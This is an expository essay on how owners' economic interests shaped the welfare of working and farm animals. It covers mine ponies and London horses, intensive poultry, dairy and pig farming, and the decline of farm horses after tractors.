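About 70,000 ponies worked underground in British mines in 1913, when their number peaked. In deep mines they lived in stables at the bottom of the shaft and came up only for the colliery's yearly holiday. A pony typically worked an eight-hour shift and might haul thirty tons of coal in the dark, under low roofs and among moving tubs. The stables were often dry and the feed good. Many of the boys and men who drove the ponies were very fond of them and shared their food with them.

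Mining families told stories of managers who, after a roof fall, asked about the pony before they asked about the man. American miners had a saying: "Kill a mule, buy another; kill a man, hire another." These are weak evidence of what managers thought, and no accounts settle the matter, but they are right about the economics, because the mine had paid for the mule. A mule could be worth more to the owner than the man beside it and still have a short life in bad conditions. A 1911 estimate put the average working life of a coal-mine mule at three and a half years, when twenty was common above ground.

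### Elephants in the timber forests

The most encouraging figures for working animals come from Myanmar, where a state enterprise has long used elephants to drag logs out of the forest. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) examined how long female elephants lived, using records of about 800 females in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. It compared the Asian elephants in zoos with nearly 3,000 of Myanmar's timber elephants, and the African elephants with over 1,000 in Kenya's Amboseli National Park.

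Asian female elephants born in zoos had a median lifespan of 18.9 years, compared with 41.7 years for those born in captivity in timber camps. The median was more than twice as long for the elephants that pulled logs, even though those in zoos had regular food and veterinary care. For African elephants, the median was 16.9 years in zoos and 56 in Amboseli, or 35.9 in Amboseli if deaths caused by people are included.

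This shows that years of hard work need not shorten an animal's life very much. It is weaker evidence that the timber elephants lived longer because they were useful. Zoo elephants are also useful, because they bring in visitors. The timber elephants live in their species' native climate, and keepers let them loose in the forest at night to feed and meet other elephants. Zoo-born elephants did even worse than those that zoos had imported from the wild, which suggests that the harm came from something in early zoo life rather than from a lack of work. A fair test would compare more and less useful elephants in the same forest, which Clubb and colleagues did not set out to do.

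Being hard to replace may still have helped the elephants. An elephant breeds slowly and does not start full work until its late teens, so the enterprise waits many years for a replacement. It keeps a logbook on each animal, employs vets, and retires elephants at around fifty. The comparison of camp-born animals leaves out the harm done by capture, however. Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, found that timber elephants taken from the wild lived three to seven years less than those born in the camps.

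### Working horses and donkeys today

About a hundred million horses, donkeys and mules still work, mostly in poorer countries. Many belong to families who depend on a single animal for their income, so each of these animals matters more to its owners than any one horse did to an omnibus company.

The best-known large survey, *Assessment of the welfare of working horses, mules and donkeys, using health- and behaviour-based parameters* (Pritchard et al., 2005), covered 4,903 animals in Afghanistan, Egypt, India, Jordan and Pakistan. More than three-quarters had deformed limbs or an abnormal gait. About 70 per cent of the horses were thin, and harness sores were common. But fewer than 8 per cent of the animals had skin parasites, a poor coat or abnormal gums.

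The pattern is roughly what we would expect from McInerney's reasoning. The animals were fit enough to work but had the kinds of damage that work causes. Poverty also explains a good part of it. An owner who lives on a donkey's daily earnings may know that it needs a week's rest but be unable to give it one, or may never have met a farrier who could trim its feet properly. A richer owner with the same affection and the same need would probably treat it better. Whether the owner was unwilling or unable to spare the animal made little difference to the animal itself.

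### After the last day's work

Few London horses retired. A handful went to the Home of Rest for Horses in Acton, and owners sent others back to the country, hoping they would recover. Most went through a series of progressively worse jobs. A cab horse that sold for £9 after three years went to pull a tradesman's cart. It might end up pulling a coal cart from Monday to Saturday and the shabbiest kind of cab on Sunday morning, when the regular cab horses had their day off.

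This is better evidence of how price affected treatment than the comparison between cab and carriage horses, because it follows the same animals as they lost value. A horse worth £30 usually had a proper stable and a day's rest each week. When it was older, weaker and worth a third as much, it might work all seven days. Its new owner often had less money to spend on it, but he also had very little to lose by wearing it out.

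The last chapter of Gordon's *The Horse-World of Victorian London* describes his visit to the yard of Harrison Barber, a firm that killed 26,000 London horses a year. The men there put the horses' average age when killed at a little over eleven, though a well-kept horse can live past twenty-five. A cab horse usually started at four and left the cab trade at seven, so one that reached the average age had perhaps four years of second-hand work after that.

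One swing of an axe killed a horse in two seconds. Within about half an hour its hide was on a pile and its flesh was cooking for cat food. A dead cab horse was worth about a twentieth of what it had cost. Some of the horses were young and sound, including favourites killed when their master died so that they would not fall into cruel hands. Their owners had evidently seen how horses were treated once they were sold.

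Other old horses went abroad. In the early twentieth century dealers shipped worn-out British horses to Belgium and the Netherlands, where people ate horsemeat and butchers paid more for a live horse than British slaughtermen did to turn it into cat food. In 1911 an Englishwoman named Ada Cole watched some of them come off a boat at Antwerp, and she spent much of the rest of her life campaigning against the trade. Dealers exported the horses because they were still worth something, and more of them would have died at home if they had been worth nothing abroad.

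The argument about such animals is much older than the trade. In his farming handbook, Cato the Elder, a Roman statesman of the second century BC, advised the owner to sell whatever he no longer needed, including worn-out oxen, old tools, and old or sickly slaves. Plutarch, a Greek biographer writing some 250 years later, was disgusted. He said he would not sell even an ox that had grown old working for him, and that we should not treat living creatures "like shoes or pots and pans". He told of a mule that had hauled stone for the Parthenon. The Athenians let it go free, but it kept coming back to walk beside the working teams, and they voted to feed it at public expense for the rest of its life.

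Plutarch thought a decent person owed kindness to animals whether or not the law or his own interest required it. He didn't claim that the mule would repay its keep. Cato's advice matches what the carter would decide, on cost alone, about a horse that can no longer pull. Plutarch also reports that Cato left his campaign horse in Spain to spare the state the cost of shipping it home.

The British army made much the same decision after the First World War about its horses in Egypt, which had carried men and guns through the campaign in Palestine. Bringing them back would have been expensive, so the army sold them locally, about 20,000 by the usual estimate. Many went to pull carts and work in quarries.

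Dorothy Brooke, the wife of a British cavalry officer, came to Cairo in 1930 and went looking for old army horses. She found them still at work, all of them over twenty and many lame, blind or starving. She described them in a letter to the *Morning Post* in 1931, and its readers sent her money. Over the next three years she bought about 5,000 horses and mules. Most could not be saved, so she had them fed and rested for a few days and then put down. The owners were usually poor men who needed the animals, and she paid them enough to buy a replacement.

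## What happened to farm animals when farming was intensified?

A horse that cannot walk earns nothing, so even a harsh owner keeps it fit enough to pull. Rollin (2011), in *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon*, argues that a much stronger link between owners' interests and animals' welfare once protected nearly all farm animals, and that farmers broke this link after the Second World War. They did so through *intensification*, which means using breeding, feed, drugs and confinement to get more output from each animal, building or hour of labour.

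Rollin, a philosopher at Colorado State University, uses the word "husbandry" for the older way of farming. A farmer kept his animals in surroundings that suited their nature, fed them during famine, protected them from predators and helped them through difficult births. He had no other way to get meat, milk or eggs from them, so "a producer did well if and only if the animals did well". Self-interest nearly guaranteed good treatment, and laws were needed only to deal with sadists.

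After the war, farmers acquired antibiotics, vaccines, hormones and ventilation systems. Rollin calls these "technological sanders" because they let farmers force square pegs into round holes. Husbandry had meant keeping animals in conditions that suited them, but farmers could now keep them in conditions that did not. Rollin says that if a nineteenth-century farmer had caged 100,000 hens in one building, they would all have died of disease within a month. Today such a flock survives and lays, so the farmer loses nothing by the hens' suffering unless it cuts their output. On McInerney's curve, the drugs moved the point where production collapses, so owners could lower welfare further before they lost money.

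Rollin thinks this happened because officials and scientists who remembered the Depression wanted cheap, plentiful food, not because of cruelty. Intensive farming did provide that food. *Applied Animal Ethics in Industrial Food Animal Production* dates the change to American poultry farms in the 1930s, a little earlier than Rollin suggests, and notes that infectious disease increased as farmers housed animals more densely.

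Antibiotics helped the animals that received them. In *Waiting for markets to change me*, which interviews leading figures in Brazil's pig industry, one participant said that better conditions could reduce the need for antibiotics, but that withdrawing the drugs could harm the pigs. Both claims are plausible. *Linking Animal Welfare and Antibiotic Use in Pig Farming* reviews many common practices that stress pigs and make them more prone to disease. A farmer can remove the stress or treat the disease, and has a financial reason to choose whichever is cheaper.

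### How good was the old bargain?

Rollin's best stories about husbandry are about people who ignored their own interest. One year, calves on many Colorado ranches had scours, a severe diarrhoea. He spoke to half a dozen ranchers, and every one had spent more on treatment than the calves were worth. One called it "part of my bargain with the animal". Rollin contrasts the ranchers with a company that raised pigs indoors and killed sick ones with a blow to the head, because treating them individually did not pay. An employee came in on his own time, with his own medicine, and cured some of the pigs. Managers fired him immediately, and he got his job back only by proving that he had used none of the company's supplies.

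These stories are good evidence that ranchers cared about their calves, but not that self-interest protected the calves, since a rancher who thought only of money would have let them die. Rollin also mentions the Old Testament rule against muzzling an ox while it threshes grain. The rule would have been unnecessary if owners had always found it profitable to let the ox eat.

Animals often fared badly under older farming, even when their owners badly needed them. In the Scottish Highlands, before farmers grew fodder crops, cattle could be so weak by spring that neighbours had to carry them out to the new grass. Farmers did badly when their animals did, because a family whose cow starved went hungry too, but they lacked the hay to keep their cattle fed.

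Grazing animals still have some of these problems. Fisher (2020), in *Pastoral Farming Ethics and Economics*, describes cattle that spend the winter crowded onto small, muddy areas. Dairy cows usually lie down for ten to twelve hours a day, but in mud they may lie down for only three to six hours on the first day. Cattle in muddy pens also need about 25 per cent more feed to gain the same weight, which raises the owner's costs. Even so, farmers in one survey said they lacked the time or money to provide more shelter, or wanted to clear trees to make room for irrigation machinery.

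Pig farmers long ago began putting metal rings through pigs' snouts to suppress rooting, which ruins pasture and costs farmers money. In semi-natural conditions, a pig spends 20 to 30 per cent of its waking hours rooting in the ground. The ring makes this uncomfortable or painful. Fisher reports that ringed pigs leave much better grass cover and spend more time standing about doing nothing.

The worst cases from before antibiotics were probably the nineteenth-century city dairies. In New York and Brooklyn, dairymen built sheds beside distilleries and fed their cows the hot, watery grain waste. The cows stood tied in filthy stalls for months, and many developed sores and lost their teeth. Some owners inoculated them in the tail against a contagious lung disease, and the tail often rotted off. In 1858 the newspaper publisher Frank Leslie campaigned against the trade, printing drawings of men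 milking a cow too sick to stand. City families wanted fresh milk, railways and refrigeration could not yet bring enough of it from the country, and a dairyman could buy another cow when one died or stopped producing milk.

Rollin seems to be right about the mechanism but to overstate how well earlier farming treated animals. Cheap feed, crude medicine and a supply of replacements could let farmers maintain output even when their cows fared badly, a century before the technologies he calls "sanders". After 1945 farmers could do this to far more animals and for longer, and breeders began to change the animals themselves.

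### Chickens bred for meat

In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta separated the effect of breeding from the effects of other changes in chicken farming. The university keeps two strains of meat chicken, or broiler, that have not been selected for growth since 1957 and 1978 respectively. Zuidhof's team raised 180 chicks of each strain alongside 180 of a commercial strain from 2005, and kept all three groups on the same modern feed and in the same kind of pen for 56 days.

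| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Feed eaten per gram gained, to 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 g |

The 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much as the 1957 birds. Because all three strains had the same food and housing, nearly all of the difference must come from breeding. The feed figures slightly overstate the gap because the 1957 chicks spilled a lot of their food.

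Broiler chickens took ten to twelve weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and now take five or six, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. At five weeks old, nearly 18 per cent of a modern bird's body is breast muscle, twice the share in an older line.

Zuidhof's team measured growth, and the birds had far more room than on a farm, so we can learn little from the experiment about how they felt. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, Toby Knowles and colleagues at the University of Bristol scored how well 51,000 birds in 176 British commercial flocks could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk at all, although the farms had already killed the lamest birds. A chicken that limps at 40 days has nearly finished growing, and the farmer can still sell it.

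Fast growth also strains the heart and lungs, which have to supply oxygen to the extra muscle. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that, of two strains compared, the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites, a build-up of fluid that follows heart failure. Thin air makes ascites worse, so the result may not carry over to farms at sea level. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against concluding that rapid growth must lead to heart failure, and most broilers reach slaughter alive.

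The parents of these birds need to live for more than a year to produce eggs, but they inherit the same appetite and tendency to grow. If they eat freely, they become too heavy, lay badly and often die early. Farmers therefore give them between a quarter and a half of what they would choose to eat while they are growing. Rationing keeps the birds healthier and more fertile, but also hungry. Fisher points out that an animal in good condition may still feel hunger, and names breeding chickens and some sows as extreme cases. D. G. Ritchie's claim that farming guards animals against starvation is true of these birds only in the sense that they do not starve to death.

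Slower-growing chickens cost more to raise. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a chicken that reaches slaughter weight in 56 days, rather than today's 35 or so, would need 27 per cent more feed energy. Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, so the slower-growing bird would cost roughly 18 per cent more, not counting three extra weeks of housing. The paper also suggests that breeders have little left to gain from faster growth, because reaching the apparent biological limit would bring slaughter forward by only 1.2 days.

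Demand for chicken rose sharply over the same decades. The average American ate 9.4 kilograms of chicken in 1950 and 39.2 kilograms in 2005. The extra demand did not make each bird more valuable to its owner, because breeders could supply more birds ever more cheaply.

### Laying hens

A modern commercial hen lays about 285 to 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestor, the junglefowl, lays perhaps a dozen. Farmers fitted more hens into each building by keeping them in stacked wire cages. In the late 1990s an American hen commonly had around 50 square inches of floor, a little over half a sheet of letter paper.

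Real farms crowded their hens beyond the point where each one lays fewer eggs, as the invented egg barn suggested an owner would. The United Egg Producers, an American trade group, asked a committee of scientists to review the density trials, and the committee recommended 67 to 86 square inches per hen. Hens with less room laid fewer eggs and died more often. Farms had settled below that range anyway, because a hen costs little compared with her cage and the building.

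Rollin uses caged hens to argue against people such as Curtis, who judge welfare by output. If each hen lays fewer eggs but total output is still rising, a farmer who looks only at the shed's accounts will not see the drop per hen as a warning.

Taking hens out of cages can help them in some ways and harm them in others. In a study that ended in 2015, researchers from Michigan State University and the University of California, Davis, compared three hen houses on one Midwestern farm over two flocks. One had conventional cages, one had larger cages with perches and nest areas, and one was an aviary where hens could walk about and dust-bathe. The aviary hens had stronger leg and wing bones and could behave more naturally, but more than twice as many died as in the cages, partly because hens pecked one another. Eggs from the aviary cost about 36 per cent more to produce.

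A farmer choosing between these houses on profit would have picked the cages, and on that farm fewer of his hens would also have died. The caged hen lost movement and most of her natural behaviour, and neither loss appears in the farm's accounts. In the European Union, which has banned the barest cages, about 135 million hens, or 34.5 per cent of the flock, still lived in the larger kind in 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

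### Dairy cows

The average American dairy cow gave about 5,300 pounds of milk a year in 1950 and now gives more than 24,000. A cow is worth far more than a hen, and a farmer milks her every day, so dairy farming should be one of the better cases for the producers' claim that profitable animals are happy animals.

Lameness hurts the cow and costs her owner money. Laura Green and colleagues followed 900 cows on five English farms for *The Impact of Clinical Lameness on the Milk Yield of Dairy Cows*, and estimated that a lame cow lost about 360 kilograms of milk over a lactation. They also found that the cows that went lame had tended to give more milk than the others before they went lame, so high-yielding cows seem to be at greater risk of lameness.

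Surveys in many countries find that roughly a fifth to a quarter of cows are lame at any time, and Lawrence and Vigors reported little change since the 1990s. Concrete floors, wet bedding and neglected hooves all contribute, and a well-run herd can combine high yields with healthy feet, so these figures don't establish that yield is the main cause.

A cow can live for about twenty years. In most intensive dairy industries she leaves the herd two and a half to four years after her first calf, usually for slaughter. Some cows go because they are lame, infertile or ill. Others are healthy and as useful as before, but breeding makes each generation more productive than the last, so a farmer can earn more by giving their stalls to younger cows.

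Herds have grown as well. Rollin says that fifty years earlier a family could live on the milk of 50 cows, while American dairies might have 10,000 when he was writing. The profit on each cow is too small to pay for much individual attention. He also describes feedlots, the yards where farmers fatten cattle for beef. The cattle eat a diet rich in grain and low in roughage, which gives some of them liver abscesses. Feedlots make more money with this diet than without it, so they treat a certain number of sick and dead animals as a normal cost.

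### Breeding sows

Owners lose little when a single broiler or hen dies, but they lose much more when a sow, an adult female pig kept for breeding, dies. Pork Business' *The Fifth-Parity Rule* puts the break-even point at a sow's third litter, so a farmer who loses her before then loses money. A dead sow costs about $1,000, according to The Pig Site's *US sow mortality continues to climb* (2023), counting her replacement, her lost piglets and the price she would have fetched at slaughter. If replacement cost protects animals, sows should be doing well.

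American sows have been dying on farms at a rising rate. *Spatiotemporal trends of pelvic organ prolapse incidence* gives the share that died in a year as 5.68 per cent in 1997, 8.36 per cent in 2013 and 14.73 per cent in 2023. The first figure comes from a separate study, and the other two come from PigCHAMP, a company that keeps records for pig farms. The figures include sows put down on the farm but exclude the much larger number sent to slaughter each year.

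It is unclear whether the rise in sow mortality has ended. PigCHAMP's combined figure for the United States and Canada in 2024 was 12.51 per cent. Its *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gives a rate of 13.11 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, above the year before, and its *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) gives 11.39 per cent for the fourth quarter, slightly below the year before. Pork Business' *Sow Mortality Decreases for First Time in 5 Years* reports that MetaFarms, another records company, found a fall from 14 per cent in 2022 to 12.2 per cent in 2024 on 462 farms. But MetaFarms had earlier announced a record of 15.3 per cent for 2023, according to Pork Business' *Sow Death Loss Reaches All-Time High in 2023*, and in summer 2026 the trade press still put the industry figure near 15 per cent. The companies evidently count different farms. All the recent figures are well above the 2013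 rate.

Sow mortality has also risen in several European countries. *Herd-, sow-, parity- and service-level risk factors for sow mortality* reports that the rate in Spain rose from 8 or 9 per cent in 2015 to 14 or 15 per cent in 2024. Ireland's rate was lower but also rose, from 4.8 per cent in 2015 to 7.5 per cent in 2022. Teagasc (2024), Ireland's farm advisory body, says that farmers there have become more willing to put down suffering sows on the farm, so some of the recorded increase may reflect kinder decisions.

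That can't account for all of it. In a survey of 104 farms in 15 American states, cited in *Genetic parameters for pelvic organ prolapse in purebred and crossbred sows*, prolapse caused 21 per cent of sow deaths. In a prolapse, the womb, vagina or rectum slips out of the body. The Pig Site mostly blames the last ten years of breeding, which produced leaner sows with smaller appetites that are emaciated by the end of nursing. This is a trade commentator's judgement, and there are other causes, including disease and lameness.

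Meanwhile, sows have become more productive. Between 2020 and 2024, the average sow in the MetaFarms herds went from weaning 25.42 pigs a year to 27.27. The average litter grew from 13.49 live piglets to 14.28, but the share that died before weaning also rose, from 12.9 to 16.4 per cent, which works out to an increase from about 1.7 deaths per litter to 2.3.

A rough calculation shows how an owner could accept more sow deaths. The Pig Site reported that sow mortality rose by 6.8 percentage points between 2014 and 2023. If each death costs a farm $1,000, the increase costs about $68 per sow each year. If the breeding that makes sows more fragile also produces two more weaned pigs per sow each year, the farm breaks even when each extra pig earns $34 above its own costs, and profits when each earns more.

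Pig farmers are trying to reduce sow deaths, which they don't describe as a good trade. *Identification of the genetic basis of sow pelvic organ prolapse* describes the financial losses as large. The best tenth of the MetaFarms farms have kept their mortality roughly level while the worst farms have raised the average, so some owners are probably losing both money and sows through poor management. The sows' usefulness has given owners a reason to look for a remedy, but it did not stop the mortality rate from nearly tripling between 1997 and 2023.

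### Animals that specialised breeding made useless

On a traditional farm, hens laid eggs and the family ate the cockerels. Once breeders developed one kind of chicken for meat and another for eggs, males of the egg-laying kind were no longer useful, because they grow too slowly to cover the cost of their feed. Hatcheries sort the chicks on the day they hatch and kill the males, usually by gassing them or dropping them into a grinder.

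*Nearly 8 billion male chicks culled per year* estimates the world total from the number of laying hens in 176 countries, assuming that hatcheries kill about 91 male chicks a year for every 100 hens. For the United States, the method gives roughly 340 million, close to the 320 million estimated from hatchery records. Chickens are among the most useful animals to people, and hatcheries can sell the female chicks, but neither fact protects the males.

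Egg sexing lets hatcheries avoid hatching male chicks. A machine scans the egg or tests a little of its fluid, usually between days 9 and 13 of the 21-day incubation, and the hatchery removes the male eggs. By 1 June 2026 about 40 per cent of the EU's commercial laying hens came from sexed eggs (range 36 to 43 per cent), according to Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing*. The group is a nonprofit that promotes the technology, and it got most of its data from the companies that make the machines. It puts the share at 52 per cent in Norway and at least 85 per cent in Switzerland. In the United States the share is under 1 per cent, though producers with over 4 per cent of the country's hens have announced that they will switch.

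This is still a small change globally. European hatcheries now produce about 100 million sexed hens a year, which spares roughly the same number of males, or about one for every eighty that hatcheries kill worldwide.

Cost can't have been much of an obstacle to ending the routine killing of male chicks. The European Commission is preparing a law that would end it after five years, and a leaked draft described by FarmingUK puts the added cost at about 0.1 euro cents per egg, or 30 cents a year for a hen that lays 300 eggs. Hatcheries in Norway and Switzerland adopted egg-sexing machines without a legal ban, but much of the growth elsewhere followed bans in Germany and France. AgFunderNews' *In-ovo sexing hits 40% penetration in the EU* reports that it is far from proven that American shoppers will pay extra. While killing the chicks was free and legal, most hatcheries had no reason to pay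 for the machines.

Whether sexing eggs spares the males all suffering depends on when an embryo begins to feel pain. The estimate of 8 billion comes with the claim that pain begins well before hatching. *Ban of day-old chick culling* (2026) argues more cautiously that neither nerve pathways nor electrical recordings from the embryo prove that it feels anything. In either case, testing earlier lowers the risk of causing pain.

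Dairy farms have a similar surplus. A cow gives milk only after she has a calf. About half of calves are male, and bulls from milking breeds make poor beef. Some farmers raise these calves for veal or beef, and others have them killed within days. New Zealand slaughters nearly two million very young dairy calves a year.

Usefulness has recently begun to help some dairy calves. Farmers can use sex-sorted semen to get daughters from their best cows, then mate the other cows to beef bulls, whose calves grow more muscle. When American cattle were scarce in 2025, a newborn cross could sell for $1,000 or more. A calf worth nothing may not survive its first week, but one at that price gets milk, warmth and veterinary care, and lives for a year or more before slaughter.

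### What the animals gained

Intensive farming also removed some old causes of suffering. A hen in a shed is safe from foxes and hawks. Pigs on slatted floors pick up fewer worms than pigs on soil. Housing shelters both animals from freezing nights. Vaccines have controlled diseases that used to wipe out whole flocks.

According to the National Chicken Council, about 18 per cent of American broilers died before reaching market in 1925, compared with about 5 per cent in recent years. Part of the improvement comes from the birds' shorter lives, since they now reach market in about 47 days rather than 112. Allowing for that, the risk of dying on any given day has fallen by a little over a third, which is a real gain for the birds but a much smaller one than the overall death rates suggest.

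In *Animal welfare for production and working animals*, a paper for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Doyle, Cripps and colleagues (2025) find strong links between better welfare and better production across species. They give many examples of the two improving together, and say that good welfare can make economic sense in the long run. But they also observe that farmers rarely consider animals' behavioural and emotional needs, and that measures to improve health usually don't meet those needs. The evidence on each kind of animal shows much the same split between health and these other needs, as we would expect if owners follow their own interest.

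### More animals than ever

If we count only population, no animals have gained more from humans than farm animals. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle and nearly a billion pigs. Animal Law Europe's *A Lifetime of Suffering*, a campaigning brief, says people slaughter around 70 billion chickens a year, and recent counts by the Food and Agriculture Organization are above 75 billion. Leslie Stephen's remark that the pig has a stake in the demand for bacon applies even more to the chicken.

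The annual count reflects how quickly farmers replace chickens more than how many are alive at once. If each of 75 billion broilers lives for about six weeks, fewer than nine billion are alive at any moment. In 1925 a farmer needed 112 days to raise a bird and could fill his shed about three times a year. A farmer today can raise a bird in six weeks and fill the shed six times a year, even with two weeks to clean up between flocks. The number of chickens raised each year has gone up partly because each one lives less than half as long.

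## What happened to horses when engines replaced them?

Chickens and cattle multiplied because no machine could make eggs, milk or meat without them, but people had kept horses mainly to pull things, which engines could also do. In the United States, the number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, though riding has raised it since. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) use prices, breeding records and farm censuses to trace what owners did with these animals once they had a substitute.

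Horses disappeared from the cities first. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that 3.45 million lived off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The 1925 figure may be too low. Frame (1927), in *The Horse and Mule Outlook*, thought there were about 1.7 million horses and mules off farms in 1926. *Editorial Warns of Coming Shortage of Horses and Mules, 1936* (2013), which reprints a piece from a southern farm magazine, put the number at 500,000.

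City firms bought their horses from farms and rarely bred their own. A street railway whose horses lasted four or five years could empty its stables within that time by no longer buying horses, without any horse leaving earlier than usual. But worn streetcar and cab horses had usually gone on to pull carts, and trucks were replacing the carts too. There seems to be no count of what happened to the last city horses.

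### Why farmers kept both horses and tractors

Until tractors could do every job, a farmer who bought one still needed a team of horses. The first petrol tractors were huge machines that could plough or drive a threshing machine but could not weed between rows of growing corn. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, then made tractors good at hauling.

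*Sources of Power on Minnesota Farms* (Cavert, 1930) reports a survey of 538 farmers, most of them more prosperous than average. Their tractors did the heavy field work and their horses did the light work. Each tractor had replaced two horses on average, and the owners expected to give up about one more within five years. Even so, 99 per cent of the farmers thought they would still be using horses in 1934. About three-quarters of the tractor owners preferred their hired men to work with horses. As late as 1940, only 4.5 per cent of American farms had a tractor and no horses or mules, while 18.6 per cent had both.

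Tractors also kept horses in work by lowering the price of horses. Farmers could not quickly reduce the number of horses, and unneeded horses still had to be fed, so owners accepted lower prices. As tractor prices dropped in the 1910s and early 1920s, horse prices dropped nearly as fast. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, adjusted for inflation.

Feed became cheaper for a related reason. A farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year, and in 1915 the country's horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland. When a tractor replaced a horse, the farmer could use those acres to grow something to sell. The extra crops lowered prices, including the price of hay. Feed was the largest expense of keeping a horse, so the remaining horses cost less to keep. Olmstead and Rhode write that the tractor "made its major rival more competitive in the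 short run".

Studies that compared costs in a single year often found little difference between a tractor and a team of horses, partly because horses had become cheaper. The economist Gregory Clark later compared this to the way workers might stay competitive by accepting lower wages.

Falling prices weakened one of the horse's protections. By the carter's sums, sparing a horse paid only when another was expensive. According to Frame, the average farm price of a horse in Missouri fell from $120 in 1918 to $53 in 1924, so a farmer who ruined a horse in 1924 lost less than half as much money as he would have in 1918. But he probably also had less work for it, so we can't conclude that he worked it harder.

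Tractors were only one cause of the early decline. Farms had about 800,000 tractors by 1927. If each replaced two horses, as tractors did in Minnesota, they account for 1.6 million of the 5.4 million horses and mules that farms had lost since 1919. Frame also blamed trucks, and the cars that replaced the horses farming families drove to town. Low crop prices had led some farmers to abandon land, which reduced the need for work animals. Horse prices had also long moved in a cycle of about 22 years, which was due to turn down after a peak in 1911.

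### Dobbin's q

Olmstead and Rhode explain the fall in horse numbers with a ratio that they are tempted to call "Dobbin's q". Dobbin is a traditional name for a farm horse, and the pun is on Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another. For horses:

*q* = price of a grown horse / cost of rearing a colt

Suppose it costs $100 to raise a colt until it can work. If grown horses sell for $130, *q* is 1.3 and breeding pays. If they sell for $80, *q* is 0.8, and buying a horse is cheaper than raising one.

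To calculate the ratio *q*, Olmstead and Rhode took the cost of rearing colts from a 1912 government survey and adjusted it for later changes in the prices of grain, hay, labour and land. From 1914 to 1960, *q* moved closely with colts as a share of all horses and mules. A lasting 10 per cent fall in *q* reduced that share by about 6.8 to 9.2 per cent over that year and the next three.

Breeders could cut back quickly because few male horses were able to breed. The US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) lists 8 million geldings (castrated males) and 129,000 stallions on farms in 1920. By the mid-1920s, the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to sire mules) as ten years before. In its 1931 yearbook, the department estimated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts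 needed each year to keep numbers steady.

With so few colts, the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from about 1925, reported that 43 per cent of farm horses were ten or older and 11 per cent were under four. The higher average doesn't mean that horses were living longer, since a shortage of young animals is enough to raise it.

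Farmers had largely stopped investing in horses while they still relied on them. A farmer could work a mare every day of the season and see no point in breeding from her. By the mid-1920s, horses usually made up 15 to 30 per cent of the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year, yet in 1930 animals still supplied about 60 per cent of the pulling power on farms.

Few people at the time expected horses to vanish. The Department of Agriculture worried about a shortage and, according to Time, advised farmers to breed more mares. Cavert predicted a "decided rise" in horse prices, and Frame thought the horseless farm was a long way off. In late 1919, breeders and related trades formed the Horse Association of America to argue for draft animals. Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, admitted that horsemen had been "living in a fool's paradise", according to a chapter by the historian George Ellenberg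 reprinted in Miller's *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*. They had assumed that farmers would never give up their horses, so they had not answered the tractor makers' claims.

The forecasts of a shortage had a reasonable basis, because fewer colts would mean fewer working horses a few years later. Breeding did pick up a little in the 1930s, but by the time those colts were grown, tractors could do more of their work.

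### Horses with little to do

Frame worked out whether a Missouri farmer should keep a surplus horse through the winter. Prices were usually highest in May, when farmers needed horses for planting. But a horse held from the beginning of August until May would gain only about $5 in value, and the owner would have to feed it for nine months and risk its death. "Most decidedly it would not pay", Frame wrote. On a wheat farm, horses had work until November, and the expected gain from keeping one for the six months until May was $10.50, which left $1.75 a month for feed. That might be worthwhile if the horse could live on cornstalks and cheap hay that had no other use.

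Many farmers kept their old horses anyway. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to farmers' attachment to the animals and partly to jobs that early tractors could not do. They also suggest that farmers' reluctance to send horses to slaughter slowed the switch to machines.

Horses with little work were still common decades later. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a Department of Agriculture report, describes a survey of how farmers used their animals in 1956. About 15 per cent of the horses and mules did no farm work or were used only for riding. Two-thirds of the farms that did work their animals used them on fewer than ten days that year. Some owners grew a few acres of cotton or tobacco and could not afford a tractor, so those few days may have mattered a great deal to them. Others already had a tractor and could probably have managed without the horse.

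The survey did not cover the horses' condition, so an idle horse might have been resting in a good pasture or going hungry. Cavert found that farmers had cut the grain they fed each horse by 21 per cent in New York and 42 per cent in Minnesota. Horses need less grain when they work less, so this may have done them no harm. Horses on the tractor farms he surveyed weighed about as much as those on the other farms, which is some evidence that their owners had not let them starve. But these farmers were better off, and the comparison leaves out horses that had already been sold.

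### Selling horses to the South

Farmers in the cotton states bought many of their horses and mules from farther north. They were slow to adopt tractors because machines could not yet pick cotton. Frame believed the South would always be a market for surplus animals from the central and western states.

Tractor dealers used this market too. Caterpillar's dealers in California accepted horses in part payment for new machines. Selling the horses nearby would have made horses cheaper for the farmers they hoped would buy tractors, so the dealers shipped them to the South, where people still needed them. What work the horses did there, and for whom, is unknown.

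The shipments helped lower horse prices across the South. Only 1.3 per cent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had tractors in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920. A Tennessee farmer might need his horse as much as ever, but he could replace it for half the price because farmers in other states had bought tractors. An animal can therefore lose the protection of being expensive to replace, even where nobody has a substitute for it.

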